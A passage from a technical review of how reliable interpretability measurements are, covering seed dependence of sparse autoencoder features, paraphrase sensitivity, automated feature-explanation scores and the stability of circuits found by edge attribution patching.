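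The ReLU dictionaries are the most reproducible, but they need more active features than TopK to describe each token equally well. With about 60 active features, ReLU reproduces less of GPT-2's activity than TopK does. It needs 91 to explain roughly as much variance as TopK does with 32.

### A plane that recurs with different axes

If a feature doesn't reappear in the new dictionary, the dictionary may have missed that part of the network's activity, or it may have divided the same activity into different features.

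Suppose a model represents the hour of the day as a direction in a plane, like the hand of a 24-hour clock. Midnight is at 0°, and each hour adds 15°. Two autoencoders each learn three features in this plane.

| Run A | Direction | Run B | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | (1, 0) | 4 a.m. | (0.5, 0.87) |
| 8 a.m. | (−0.5, 0.87) | Noon | (−1, 0) |
| 4 p.m. | (−0.5, −0.87) | 8 p.m. | (0.5, −0.87) |

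Every feature in run A is at least 60° from every feature in run B, so no similarity exceeds 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the two runs share nothing. Yet both describe every hour exactly. The activity for 2 a.m. might be (1.5, 0.87), which is

2 × midnight + 1 × 8 a.m. in run A
2 × 4 a.m. + 1 × 8 p.m. in run B

Each description uses two features. All six labels are accurate, and reconstruction quality gives no reason to prefer one run over the other. The same plane appears in both runs, but the directions used to describe it depend on the seed.

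The example also suggests one reason why TopK depends more on the seed. Describing midnight takes a total strength of 1 in run A, but 2 in run B, which has to add its features for 4 a.m. and 8 p.m. If most texts mentioned midnight, 8 a.m. or 4 p.m., a penalty on total strength would favour run A's features. Either set would satisfy a TopK rule that allows two active features.

Gerasimov and colleagues simulated this situation by generating 32-dimensional data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

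Evidence from GPT-2 suggests that unstable features share a recurring subspace. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features described those of other runs almost as well. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their directions in one run did nearly as well on another. But by the study's measure, the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions (compared with 80% for the stable ones), and two random subspaces of that size would already overlap substantially. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their results don't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

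### Features that drop out under paraphrase

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features in a fixed dictionary stay active when the wording changes. They used language models to write new texts similar to those on which a feature is active, then measured the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it was active on the new texts. Many features that looked interpretable had low sensitivity, and average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider.

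Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK autoencoders. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short web texts and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the probability that a feature active on the original text is also active on a paraphrase. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of K. The figures below are for rare features, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample of activations.

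| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| K of 32, 64 or 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 features | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising K lowered sensitivity by almost 15 percentage points, while quadrupling the dictionary size had almost no effect. Wider dictionaries may therefore have looked worse in earlier work partly because researchers often raise K at the same time. A larger K also made the reconstruction more accurate, so tuning the autoencoder only for accuracy would have made its rare features less dependable.

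Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the selection rule, which keeps only the K highest-ranked features. If K is 128 and a feature ranks 128th, a slight change in the activity can put another feature ahead of it, and its strength then becomes zero even though its score has barely changed. In one example, a rare feature fell from 128th place to 155th when a paraphrase described the band BIGBANG as surpassing language barriers instead of transcending language.

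To test this explanation, the team sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by how far their scores were above the cut-off.

| Average rank on the original text | 120 | 104 | 88 | 72 | 56 | 41 | 26 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that dropped out on the paraphrase | 94% | 90% | 83% | 68% | 45% | 20% | 8% | 0.6% |

The explanation predicts this pattern, which resembles the problem with circuits whose cut-off falls among heads with nearly equal scores. But when K is large, some selected features have negative scores, which the autoencoder also sets to zero. A feature can therefore drop out while still among the top 128, so competition isn't the only cause.

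The proposed repair adds a term to the autoencoder's training. For each feature that is active on the original text, let a be its score on the paraphrase, and let B be a weighted average of the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cut-off. The feature incurs a penalty of

max(0, 0.01 − (a − B))

This is zero if the feature stays clearly ahead of those competitors, and it grows as the feature falls behind. On texts the team had used to choose the settings, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare features by 12.3 points. On new texts the gain was 8.8 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. The repair added 1.7 points in a Qwen model, whose unrepaired autoencoder already scored 0.93, and made almost no difference in Gemma-2-9B.

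The gain is smaller than the effect of changing the texts. The same unrepaired autoencoders scored 0.585 on the first collection of paraphrases and 0.467 on the second, a difference of nearly 0.12. The published standard errors, at most 0.017 for these two scores, cover variation between training seeds but not between texts. Sensitivity scores therefore need a reliability check too, which could be as simple as computing them on two halves of the original texts.

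Some of the gain also has nothing to do with meaning. Huang and colleagues measured the share of active features that stayed active on the true paraphrase and the share that stayed active on a paraphrase of some other text. The repair raised the first share from 0.690 to 0.755, and the reported gap between the two implies that the second rose from about 0.45 to 0.51. Most of the improvement therefore came from features becoming more likely to stay active whatever the text said. High sensitivity is likewise unremarkable in common features, because a feature that is active on most texts will usually stay active on a paraphrase even if it has no connection to the meaning.

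These results also cover a limited set of cases. The team averaged each text's activity over its tokens before applying the autoencoder, but researchers usually study features one token at a time. About three quarters of the features that were ever active in the largest dictionary were active too rarely to be included in the sensitivity figures.

### Split-half reliability of responses to new wording

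Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, report what they call split-half reliabilities of 0.68 to 0.80. The 27 published autoencoders they studied cover eight language models, and none of the autoencoders used the TopK rule. They changed each of 1,000 prompts in six ways: adding irrelevant text, adding a competing task, adding instructions about how to respond, putting the request in a formatted wrapper, inserting punctuation and substituting words. Each kind of change had 15 variants, three from each of five methods. They measured every feature at the end of a phrase that was identical in all the variants.

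They divided each prompt's 15 variants into two parts, always of unequal size. They used one part to select up to 20 features that changed strongly and in a consistent direction, and the other to evaluate those features. They did not split the set of prompts.

| Variants for selection / evaluation | 3 / 12 | 5 / 10 | 8 / 7 | 10 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability with the selected features | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
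| Reliability with the average over all features | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Jaccard index of features selected in different splits | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Mei and Ma don't state which scores they correlated or whether they corrected for length, but their figures rule out some possibilities. The average over all features involves no selection, so the coefficient must describe the size of the response and not which features responded. It also can't be a plain correlation between the two parts. For the average over all features, that correlation would be the same whether five variants came first or ten did, but the reported values are 0.80 and 0.62.

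The number of evaluation variants seems to matter most. Given a reliability of 0.62 with five variants, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.69 with seven, 0.76 with ten and 0.79 with twelve. The reported values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.86 follow the same pattern but rise somewhat more steeply.

The range of 0.68 to 0.80 is therefore evidence that the size of the response to rewording is fairly reproducible. It doesn't show that the same features respond each time. The Jaccard index is a more direct measure of that, and a value of 0.39 means that two selected sets of equal size share about 56% of their features. The higher value of 0.65 partly reflects shared material, since two random selections of ten variants out of 15 share between six and seven variants on average.

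Mei and Ma tested recurrence more directly by checking whether the selected features changed in the same direction on variants not used to select them. The direction matched 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same pool of candidates. When they left one of the five methods out of the selection and tested on its variants, the figure was still 89%.

Their data also show that active features change with context in autoencoders without a TopK rule. When a word elsewhere in the prompt was replaced, the features active at the unchanged phrase had a Jaccard index of 0.78 with the original ones. When irrelevant text was added, the index was 0.38. Not all of this change is unreliability, because the added text gives the model more information to represent, which should change its activity.

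A reproducible change may also have no consequences. Mei and Ma trained simple classifiers on the features of two models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Rewording the requests changed 4% to 10% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the kind of rewording. The average size of the selected features' responses predicted repeated errors hardly better than chance.

### What seed dependence means for claims about features

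Seed dependence is most serious for researchers who hope that autoencoders will reveal the features a network really uses. Paulo and Belrose trace this hope to proposals to list all of a model's features, which might let someone verify that the model will never lie. Such a list presupposes that there is one correct decomposition and a method that finds it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's dictionary of features is better seen as one useful way to divide up a network's activity.

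That view is enough for many claims. As with neurons, a feature's label can be accurate even if other training runs lack the feature. In the clock example, all six features are good detectors of the hours they represent. Showing that a label is accurate requires evidence from new prompts, and the training seed is irrelevant.

Claims about the effect of removing a feature are less secure. Removing the midnight feature from run A's description of 2 a.m. leaves activity that points to 8 a.m. In run B, removing the 4 a.m. feature leaves activity that points to 8 p.m. Changing only the seed could therefore lead a researcher to different conclusions about how the model handles early-morning hours. Removing the whole plane gives the same result in both runs, so a claim about a subspace can still hold after retraining even when claims about the feature directions within it don't. Circuits built from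 features have the same problem, and several circuits may also explain the same behaviour.

Seed dependence does the most damage to claims that a model lacks a feature. If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in any one run, a single dictionary will miss it 70% of the time, and nine dictionaries will all miss it about 4% of the time. More runs help, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiment the share of features unique to one run fell slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Failing to find a deception feature in one dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

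Stability still matters if dictionaries are regarded as merely useful. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically written descriptions of the resulting features could still score well, but the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply. Checking for recurrence can therefore reveal a failure that is not apparent from plausible descriptions.

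Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that a dictionary can be made more stable without much loss of accuracy. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reproduced GPT-2's activity almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. During that training, however, some features shifted towards directions that recur less often. They take this as a sign that such directions help with reconstruction, which is a reason not to discard a feature solely because other runs lack it.

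## Scores for written explanations of features

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and then have a model score each one. Papers often compare autoencoders by the average score of their labels. Each score is computed from a small sample of texts, much as a head's importance score is computed from a sample of prompts.

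### How a model writes and scores a description

*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the standard method to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The explaining model reads the passages on which a neuron or feature is most active and summarizes what they have in common, for example as "legal clauses". A scoring model then uses the description to predict how active the neuron is at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the GPT-2 XL project, only about 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

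Researchers have since added cheaper scores.

| Score | What the scoring model does | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's activity | Correlation with actual activity; 0 is chance |
| Detection | Says which texts activate the feature | Success at separating active from inactive texts; 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Says whether marked tokens fit the description | Success at separating correct from incorrect marks; 0.5 is chance |
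| Purity | Rates how clearly each text expresses the concept | Whether the feature is most active on texts that express it; 1 is best |

A description's score varies by chance with the texts shown to the explaining model and the texts used for scoring. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, used 15 texts per feature to write the description and 14 others to score it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages scores across 1,000 features but tests each description on only four active and four inactive texts. A description scores 1 if all eight texts are classified correctly, and missing one active text lowers the score to 0.86.

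Feldhus and Kopf warn that feature descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the model that writes them. *C²R* (2026) reports that scores from two scoring models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of autoencoder.

### Test-retest correlation and alpha in 2024

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied classical test theory to several measures of how readable a neuron or feature is and how much it affects the output. They computed these measures for 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from small language models, and required a reliability of 0.9, following a psychometrics textbook.

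Each measure was computed twice to assess its test-retest reliability. Only the score based on a language model failed, since the other measures involve no random step and give the same result each time. For Cronbach's alpha, ten batches of text were treated as the items of a test, each batch containing 256 passages of 128 tokens. Three more measures had too low an alpha, one based on gradients of the training loss and two on how often words occur together.

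The language-model score correlated at 0.70 with human ratings of readability. A measure's correlation with any other measure can't exceed the square root of its own reliability, so the score's reliability was probably at least about 0.5. A reliability of 0.5 is too low to trust the score of a single feature, but it may be enough to compare averages over many features.

### The variance study of July 2026

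van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much each choice in this procedure changes the scores. They studied autoencoders for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. The actual number ranged from 100 to 267. Each experiment changed one thing:

- **Corpus:** four collections of text (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code), with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each.
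- **Draw:** five random draws of ten texts from the 100 on which a feature was most active.
- **Explaining model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- **Wording:** the original description and three paraphrases.
- **Architecture:** three types of autoencoder.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show how much the scoring model matters.

The next table gives the intraclass correlations, which compare stable differences between features with the changes in each feature's own score. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

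| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a description barely changed the simulation and detection scores, while changing the texts changed most of the ranking. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which might have made the wording look less important than it is. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the coefficients for simulation and detection were still 0.80 and 0.87.

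A low coefficient for the corpus isn't necessarily a fault, because a feature for legal language may have little to respond to in computer code. Some features can't be scored at all on some corpora. In the Pile sample, 258 Pythia features were active somewhere, but only 215 were in the Wikipedia sample. Differences between corpora can't explain a low coefficient for the draw. Fuzzing averages were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, which leaves little real variation between features to detect.

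van der Ben and colleagues also divided the variance in scores among the five sources. The figures are percentages, again for Pythia and then Apertus.

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explaining model | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
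| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed table. A few values differ in the main text, which, for example, gives 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores, but the largest source is the same in both.

The paper's main conclusion is that the first four sources together outweigh architecture for every score and both models. However, the five shares add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for lasting differences between features. The comparison also puts architecture at a disadvantage, because features from different autoencoders can't be matched, so its share can only reflect differences between whole groups of features. On Pythia, average detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across architectures. These ranges are fairly similar, but the corpus share is 60%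 and the architecture share is 1%. The corpus share presumably includes changes in individual features that cancel out in the average.

### A stable average over unstable features

Detection scores on Pythia show this cancelling. Their intraclass correlation was 0.18, yet the average score hardly changed over the five draws (0.611, 0.617, 0.629, 0.618 and 0.616).

The standard deviation across features was about 0.056, so with a reliability of 0.18, the standard error of measurement for one feature is 0.056 × √(1 − 0.18), or about 0.05. That is almost as large as the standard deviation itself, and is about how much a score changes if one of the 20 texts (ten active and ten inactive) is judged differently. If the errors are independent, averaging over 200 features divides the standard error by √200, to less than 0.004.

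On average, only about one of the ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw was also in the top ten on another draw, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. After a paraphrase, about nine of the ten stayed the same. A researcher who uses one draw to pick the best-explained features for steering or for building a circuit would therefore pick mostly different ones with another draw.

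Two autoencoders can still be compared when scores for single features are unreliable, because the comparison needs only the averages, but the gap between those averages must be large enough. It was too small in this study, where the biggest gap in detection between Pythia's three autoencoders was 0.021 and changing the draw moved the average for one of them by up to 0.018. Which type did better also depended on the score. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, had a higher detection average than the standard type (0.678 against 0.658) but a lower simulation average (0.602 against 0.756).

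### Simulation averages that moved together

For simulation, even the averages were unstable.

| Draw | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

These averages span more than half a point, but they would typically have varied by only about 0.02 if each feature had received its own independent draw. The draws also rank in the same order on two unrelated models, and purity shows the same pattern. Something about each draw must therefore have been common to all the features. A fixed seed may have picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of 100 texts, giving some draws a wider range of activity than others.

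This matters for the negative intraclass correlations, because the form used for draws counts a shift common to all features as disagreement. The published averages and standard deviations imply that removing the shift would raise the simulation coefficients to roughly 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus. Both are still very low, so the conclusion about single features holds, but part of the variance attributed to random draws probably comes from how the study made the draws.

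The descriptions were not the main problem. For one Pythia feature, three draws led to the same published description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similar descriptions do not guarantee similar scores.

Simulation scores can be much more reliable than this. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, scored 49 GPT-2 features on two sets of texts with a commercial model called Jev. The highest correlations these scores could reach, estimated from split halves, were 0.925 and 0.888. Chen collected a prediction at every token, while the July study collected only one number per text, so its correlations are based on a few numbers per feature and are bound to be noisy.

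### The Stability Check

van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers run a Stability Check before they interpret a difference in scores. The researcher repeats the scoring under several conditions that differ in one respect, by default the random draw, and computes two numbers. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the top-ranked features should be at least twice what chance would produce. The paper also asks authors to report the corpus, how they sampled the texts, the number of draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability.

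As with Mahale's circuits, an overlap that is a multiple of chance can still be small. Detection on Pythia passes the overlap requirement at 2.09 times chance, even though about one feature in ten is shared. It fails the check only because of its intraclass correlation.

A score can also pass the check while revealing little about the description. Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The incorrectly marked texts had 3.6 marks on average, and the correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule given the number of marks in the incorrect texts, but not the description, averaged 96.9% accuracy over the two kinds of text. The language models used for scoring averaged 83.8%. A stability study would not detect this cue, because it is present in every condition and so adds no variance. When Chen removed it, the accuracy of one scoring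 model barely changed, so that model had probably not relied on it. Chen did not show that any published ranking was wrong.

### Agreement between human raters

Human ratings are the usual benchmark for automated scores, but they can be unreliable too. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions about the parts of a neural network. Nine people gave 315 evaluations of its answers about an image-generating network, rating seven qualities, such as correctness and usefulness, on a five-point scale. Two raters agreed exactly 32.1% of the time and were within one point 78.4% of the time, but the intraclass correlation for a single rater averaged only 0.066. In a second set of evaluations, about an image classifier, two raters were within one point 75.9% of the time and the average correlation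 was 0.060.

Both figures can be true because the ratings cluster around 4. Suppose every rater ignores the answers and picks a rating at random: 5 with a probability of 30%, 4 with 45%, 3 with 20% and 2 with 5%. The average rating is then 4.0. Two raters agree exactly 34% of the time and are within one point 81% of the time, even though the true intraclass correlation is zero.

Experts gave lower ratings than beginners, averaging 3.76 and 4.17 respectively, but this difference is too small to explain the low coefficient of 0.066, which Chouman and colleagues attribute to experts being stricter. Based on the published agreement rates, gaps between the groups' averages account for at most about 7% of the variance in ratings, so removing them would raise the coefficient only to about 0.07. Individual raters may have differed more in strictness than the groups did, but the paper doesn't report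 their averages.

The coefficient may be low because the answers differed little from one another, as people's scores on the Stroop task do, even if the raters were careful. The ratings support the claim that people found the answers fairly good on average, but they don't support a ranking of the answers. A ranking with a reliability of 0.75 would take about 42 raters by the Spearman–Brown formula.

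Raters agreed much more in the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, in which three people rated the readability of the same 200 neurons and features. The rank correlations between pairs of raters, averaged over two kinds of readability, were 0.73 to 0.79. The items ranged from a feature for compass directions to neurons with no apparent theme, so the raters had real differences to detect.

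## Circuits found on different samples of the same task

To find a circuit automatically, a program scores every edge in the network on every prompt pair, averages each edge's scores, and keeps the edges whose averages are furthest from zero. Méloux and colleagues argue that the resulting circuit is a statistical estimate and should come with a measure of its uncertainty.

### A fast score for every edge

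GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one on 200 prompt pairs would take about 6.5 million runs of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs only two forward runs and one backward pass per pair, however many edges there are. A backward pass, also used in training, calculates how a small change anywhere inside the network would affect its output.

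For an edge that carries the output of component u to component v, the score on one prompt pair is

score ≈ (u′ − u) · g

Here u is the sender's output on the original prompt and u′ is its output on the altered prompt. The slope g, which the backward pass computes on the original prompt, is the rate at which the output measure changes with v's input. The formula assumes this rate is constant from u to u′.

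Approximate scores for the importance of edges often differ from the scores exact patching gives. Syed and colleagues compared the two in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The approximation accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact scores and made edges look about twice as important as they were. Averaged over three tasks, it was still better than ACDC, an older method that tests edges one at a time, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

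Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tried to repair the slope. Their variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), computes it at several blends of the two prompts and takes the average:

score ≈ (u′ − u) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

The blends mix the two prompts' token embeddings. Blend k of m takes a share k/m from the original prompt and the rest from the altered one, so the last blend is the original prompt. Hanna and colleagues used five blends, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP.

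An invented example shows how the slope can add noise. Suppose an edge's activity is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and changes in proportion to the blend. The output measure rises one-for-one with this activity until it levels off, at 0.9 on prompt pair A and at 1.1 on pair B.

| | Exact effect | EAP | EAP-IG with five blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Pair B | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

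The edge matters almost equally on both pairs, but EAP gives it no importance on pair A because the curve is flat at the original prompt. EAP-IG is also affected by the flat part, but in only one of its five blends.

Hanna and colleagues found that, on subject–verb agreement, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from GPT-2 small's input to its first feed-forward layer, which the task depends on. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's scores correlated with exact patching scores above 0.8, and always more strongly than EAP's did. However, the improvement was mostly limited to the most important edges. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the exact ranking than EAP's was.

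The selection step can magnify any errors that remain. Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the model's output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. If a borderline edge near the output is left out, the edges leading into the component it comes from may be left out too, even if their own scores haven't changed.

### How much edge scores vary between prompts

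Méloux and colleagues compared edges' exact effects with their approximate EAP scores in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads that a plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11__ and should complete the date with a number above 42. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean, while for EAP scores it often exceeded the mean.

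An edge matters more on some prompts than on others, so its exact effect varies from prompt to prompt, and the approximation adds further variation. Doubling the standard deviation relative to the mean quadruples the number of prompts needed to estimate the mean with the same relative precision.

Méloux and colleagues say the signal-to-noise ratio of an approximate edge score is often below 1. That ratio is for a single prompt, and averaging over prompts improves it considerably. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which matters mainly for edges near the cut-off.

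### Overlap under three kinds of resampling

To see how this variation affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object identification, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. They changed the prompts in three ways: drawing 100 bootstrap samples from the original set, generating new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

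| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
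| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| **Average** | | **0.56** | **0.79** | **0.80** |

An average of 0.56 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges, while 0.79 and 0.80 correspond to almost 90%. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum of 0.8, which only GPT-2 small's circuit for agreement reaches under the bootstrap. That circuit has a single edge, so its perfect score is weak evidence about larger circuits. Without this circuit, the bootstrap average is 0.50.

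Many of the other circuits were also tiny. With one common choice of settings, the Llama circuits for indirect objects had seven edges each. Replacing one of those edges lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.75, so a few borderline edges can produce very low values. The index for the base Llama model on this task averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of circuits overlapped heavily and others hardly at all. Méloux and colleagues saw several separate peaks in some of GPT-2 small's results. They suggest that the method may be switching between distinct circuits that score equally well, but they can't rule out a few borderline edges as the cause.

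They also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The evidence is thin, because indirect object identification is the only task in the table that allows a useful comparison between GPT-2 small and the Llama models.

Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. It averaged 0.44 under the bootstrap, 0.30 with new datasets and 0.15 with paraphrases. The paraphrase average is lower than the new-dataset average mostly because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, on which the Llama circuits did very badly. On the five combinations that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15.

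The Llama circuits for agreement show that stability can be a poor guide to accuracy. They overlapped by 0.77 and 0.80 with new datasets, but their outputs differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts.

### Why the bootstrap gave the lowest overlap

The order of the three averages is surprising. Two bootstrap samples share many prompts, while two newly generated datasets may share none, so the bootstrap should produce more agreement. If reliability is 0.50, for example, edge scores from two bootstrap samples would correlate at 0.67, and those from two fresh sets of the same size at 0.50. Circuits selected from these scores should generally also agree more across bootstrap samples than across fresh sets.

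Méloux and colleagues explain the low figure by saying that the bootstrap mimics the effect of a limited sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. But a newly generated dataset is also a limited sample, so the circuit overlap measured with it should already reflect sampling error.

The conditions probably differed in some other way. If the generated datasets were larger than the resampled ones, their averages would have been more precise. The prompts may also have differed. On indirect object identification, the base Llama model's circuits had an error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets, a larger increase than redrawing the same prompts should cause. The team had both a published dataset and a prompt generator for this task, and may have used the dataset for the bootstrap and the generator for the new datasets.

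The base Llama model's overlap on Greater-Than also fell from 0.74 to 0.42 while its error barely changed, so different prompts can't be the whole explanation. A cleaner comparison would draw samples of equal size from one large pool, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) does with four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000.

Circuits found on prompts and on their paraphrases can agree because a paraphrase can keep the original names or dates. Any error due to those names or dates then affects both circuits. The figure of 0.80 is therefore a poor estimate of the overlap to expect from entirely new prompts, and its closeness to 0.79 doesn't show that wording and sampling matter equally.

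### Changes in method

Some changes to the analysis had a larger effect than changing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method on the same data and compared each circuit with the median one. The last column of the table below gives the number of shared edges, calculated from the published sizes and overlaps.

| Model and task | Change in method | Edges in median circuit | Edges in other circuit | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
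|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | Median of scores instead of sum, and a different kind of patching | 28 | 10 | 0.086 | 3 |
| Llama Instruct, indirect object | Slopes from the original and altered prompts only | 6 | 9 | 0.071 | 1 |
| Llama, indirect object | Blends of internal activity instead of inputs | 7 | 117 | 0.042 | 5 |
| Llama, indirect object | Slopes from the original and altered prompts only | 7 | 448 | 0.016 | 7 |

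The first two circuits are almost disjoint from the median. In the last row, however, the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one, and the Jaccard index is extremely low only because the larger circuit has 441 other edges. An index below 0.1 can therefore mean that two methods found different edges or that they stopped at different sizes, and a reader needs the sizes to tell which.

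On indirect object identification, five versions found circuits of three to 12 edges in the instruction-trained Llama model, all with an error of 0.69. The errors may be the same because circuits this small barely influence the output, which comes almost entirely from the patched activity outside the circuit. If so, the choice between these circuits would be close to arbitrary.

The variation is limited. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling and several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most common, from a late feed-forward layer to the output, appeared in 92%. A researcher could report those four edges with much more confidence than any one complete circuit.

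Other studies have found similar differences between methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces software for finding and testing circuits, reports that one method's circuit for indirect objects was as faithful as those from the EAP family but contained none of the heads in the standard circuit for the task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares its main method with one that uses a different rule for the backward pass, and reports that their top 200 edges overlapped by 42% on average. In a smaller test on ten prompt pairs, ACDC's edges overlapped with those from the two gradient methods by 2% to 5%.

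### A split-half test of judging circuits

*Judge Circuits* also contains one of the most direct applications of split halves to circuits. It studies five language models that rate texts from 1 to 5. The models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), how similar two sentences are, how good an answer is (preference), and how positive a review is.

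The team used a version of EAP that also records the token positions an edge connects, because a model comparing two sentences has to move information between them. The output measure was the expected rating, so a model that gives 60% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5 scores 4.4. In half of the prompt pairs, the original prompt deserved the higher rating, and in the other half the altered one did. The team reversed the sign of the scores for one kind of pair before averaging, because otherwise an edge that scored 0.5 on one half and −0.5 on the other would have averaged zero.

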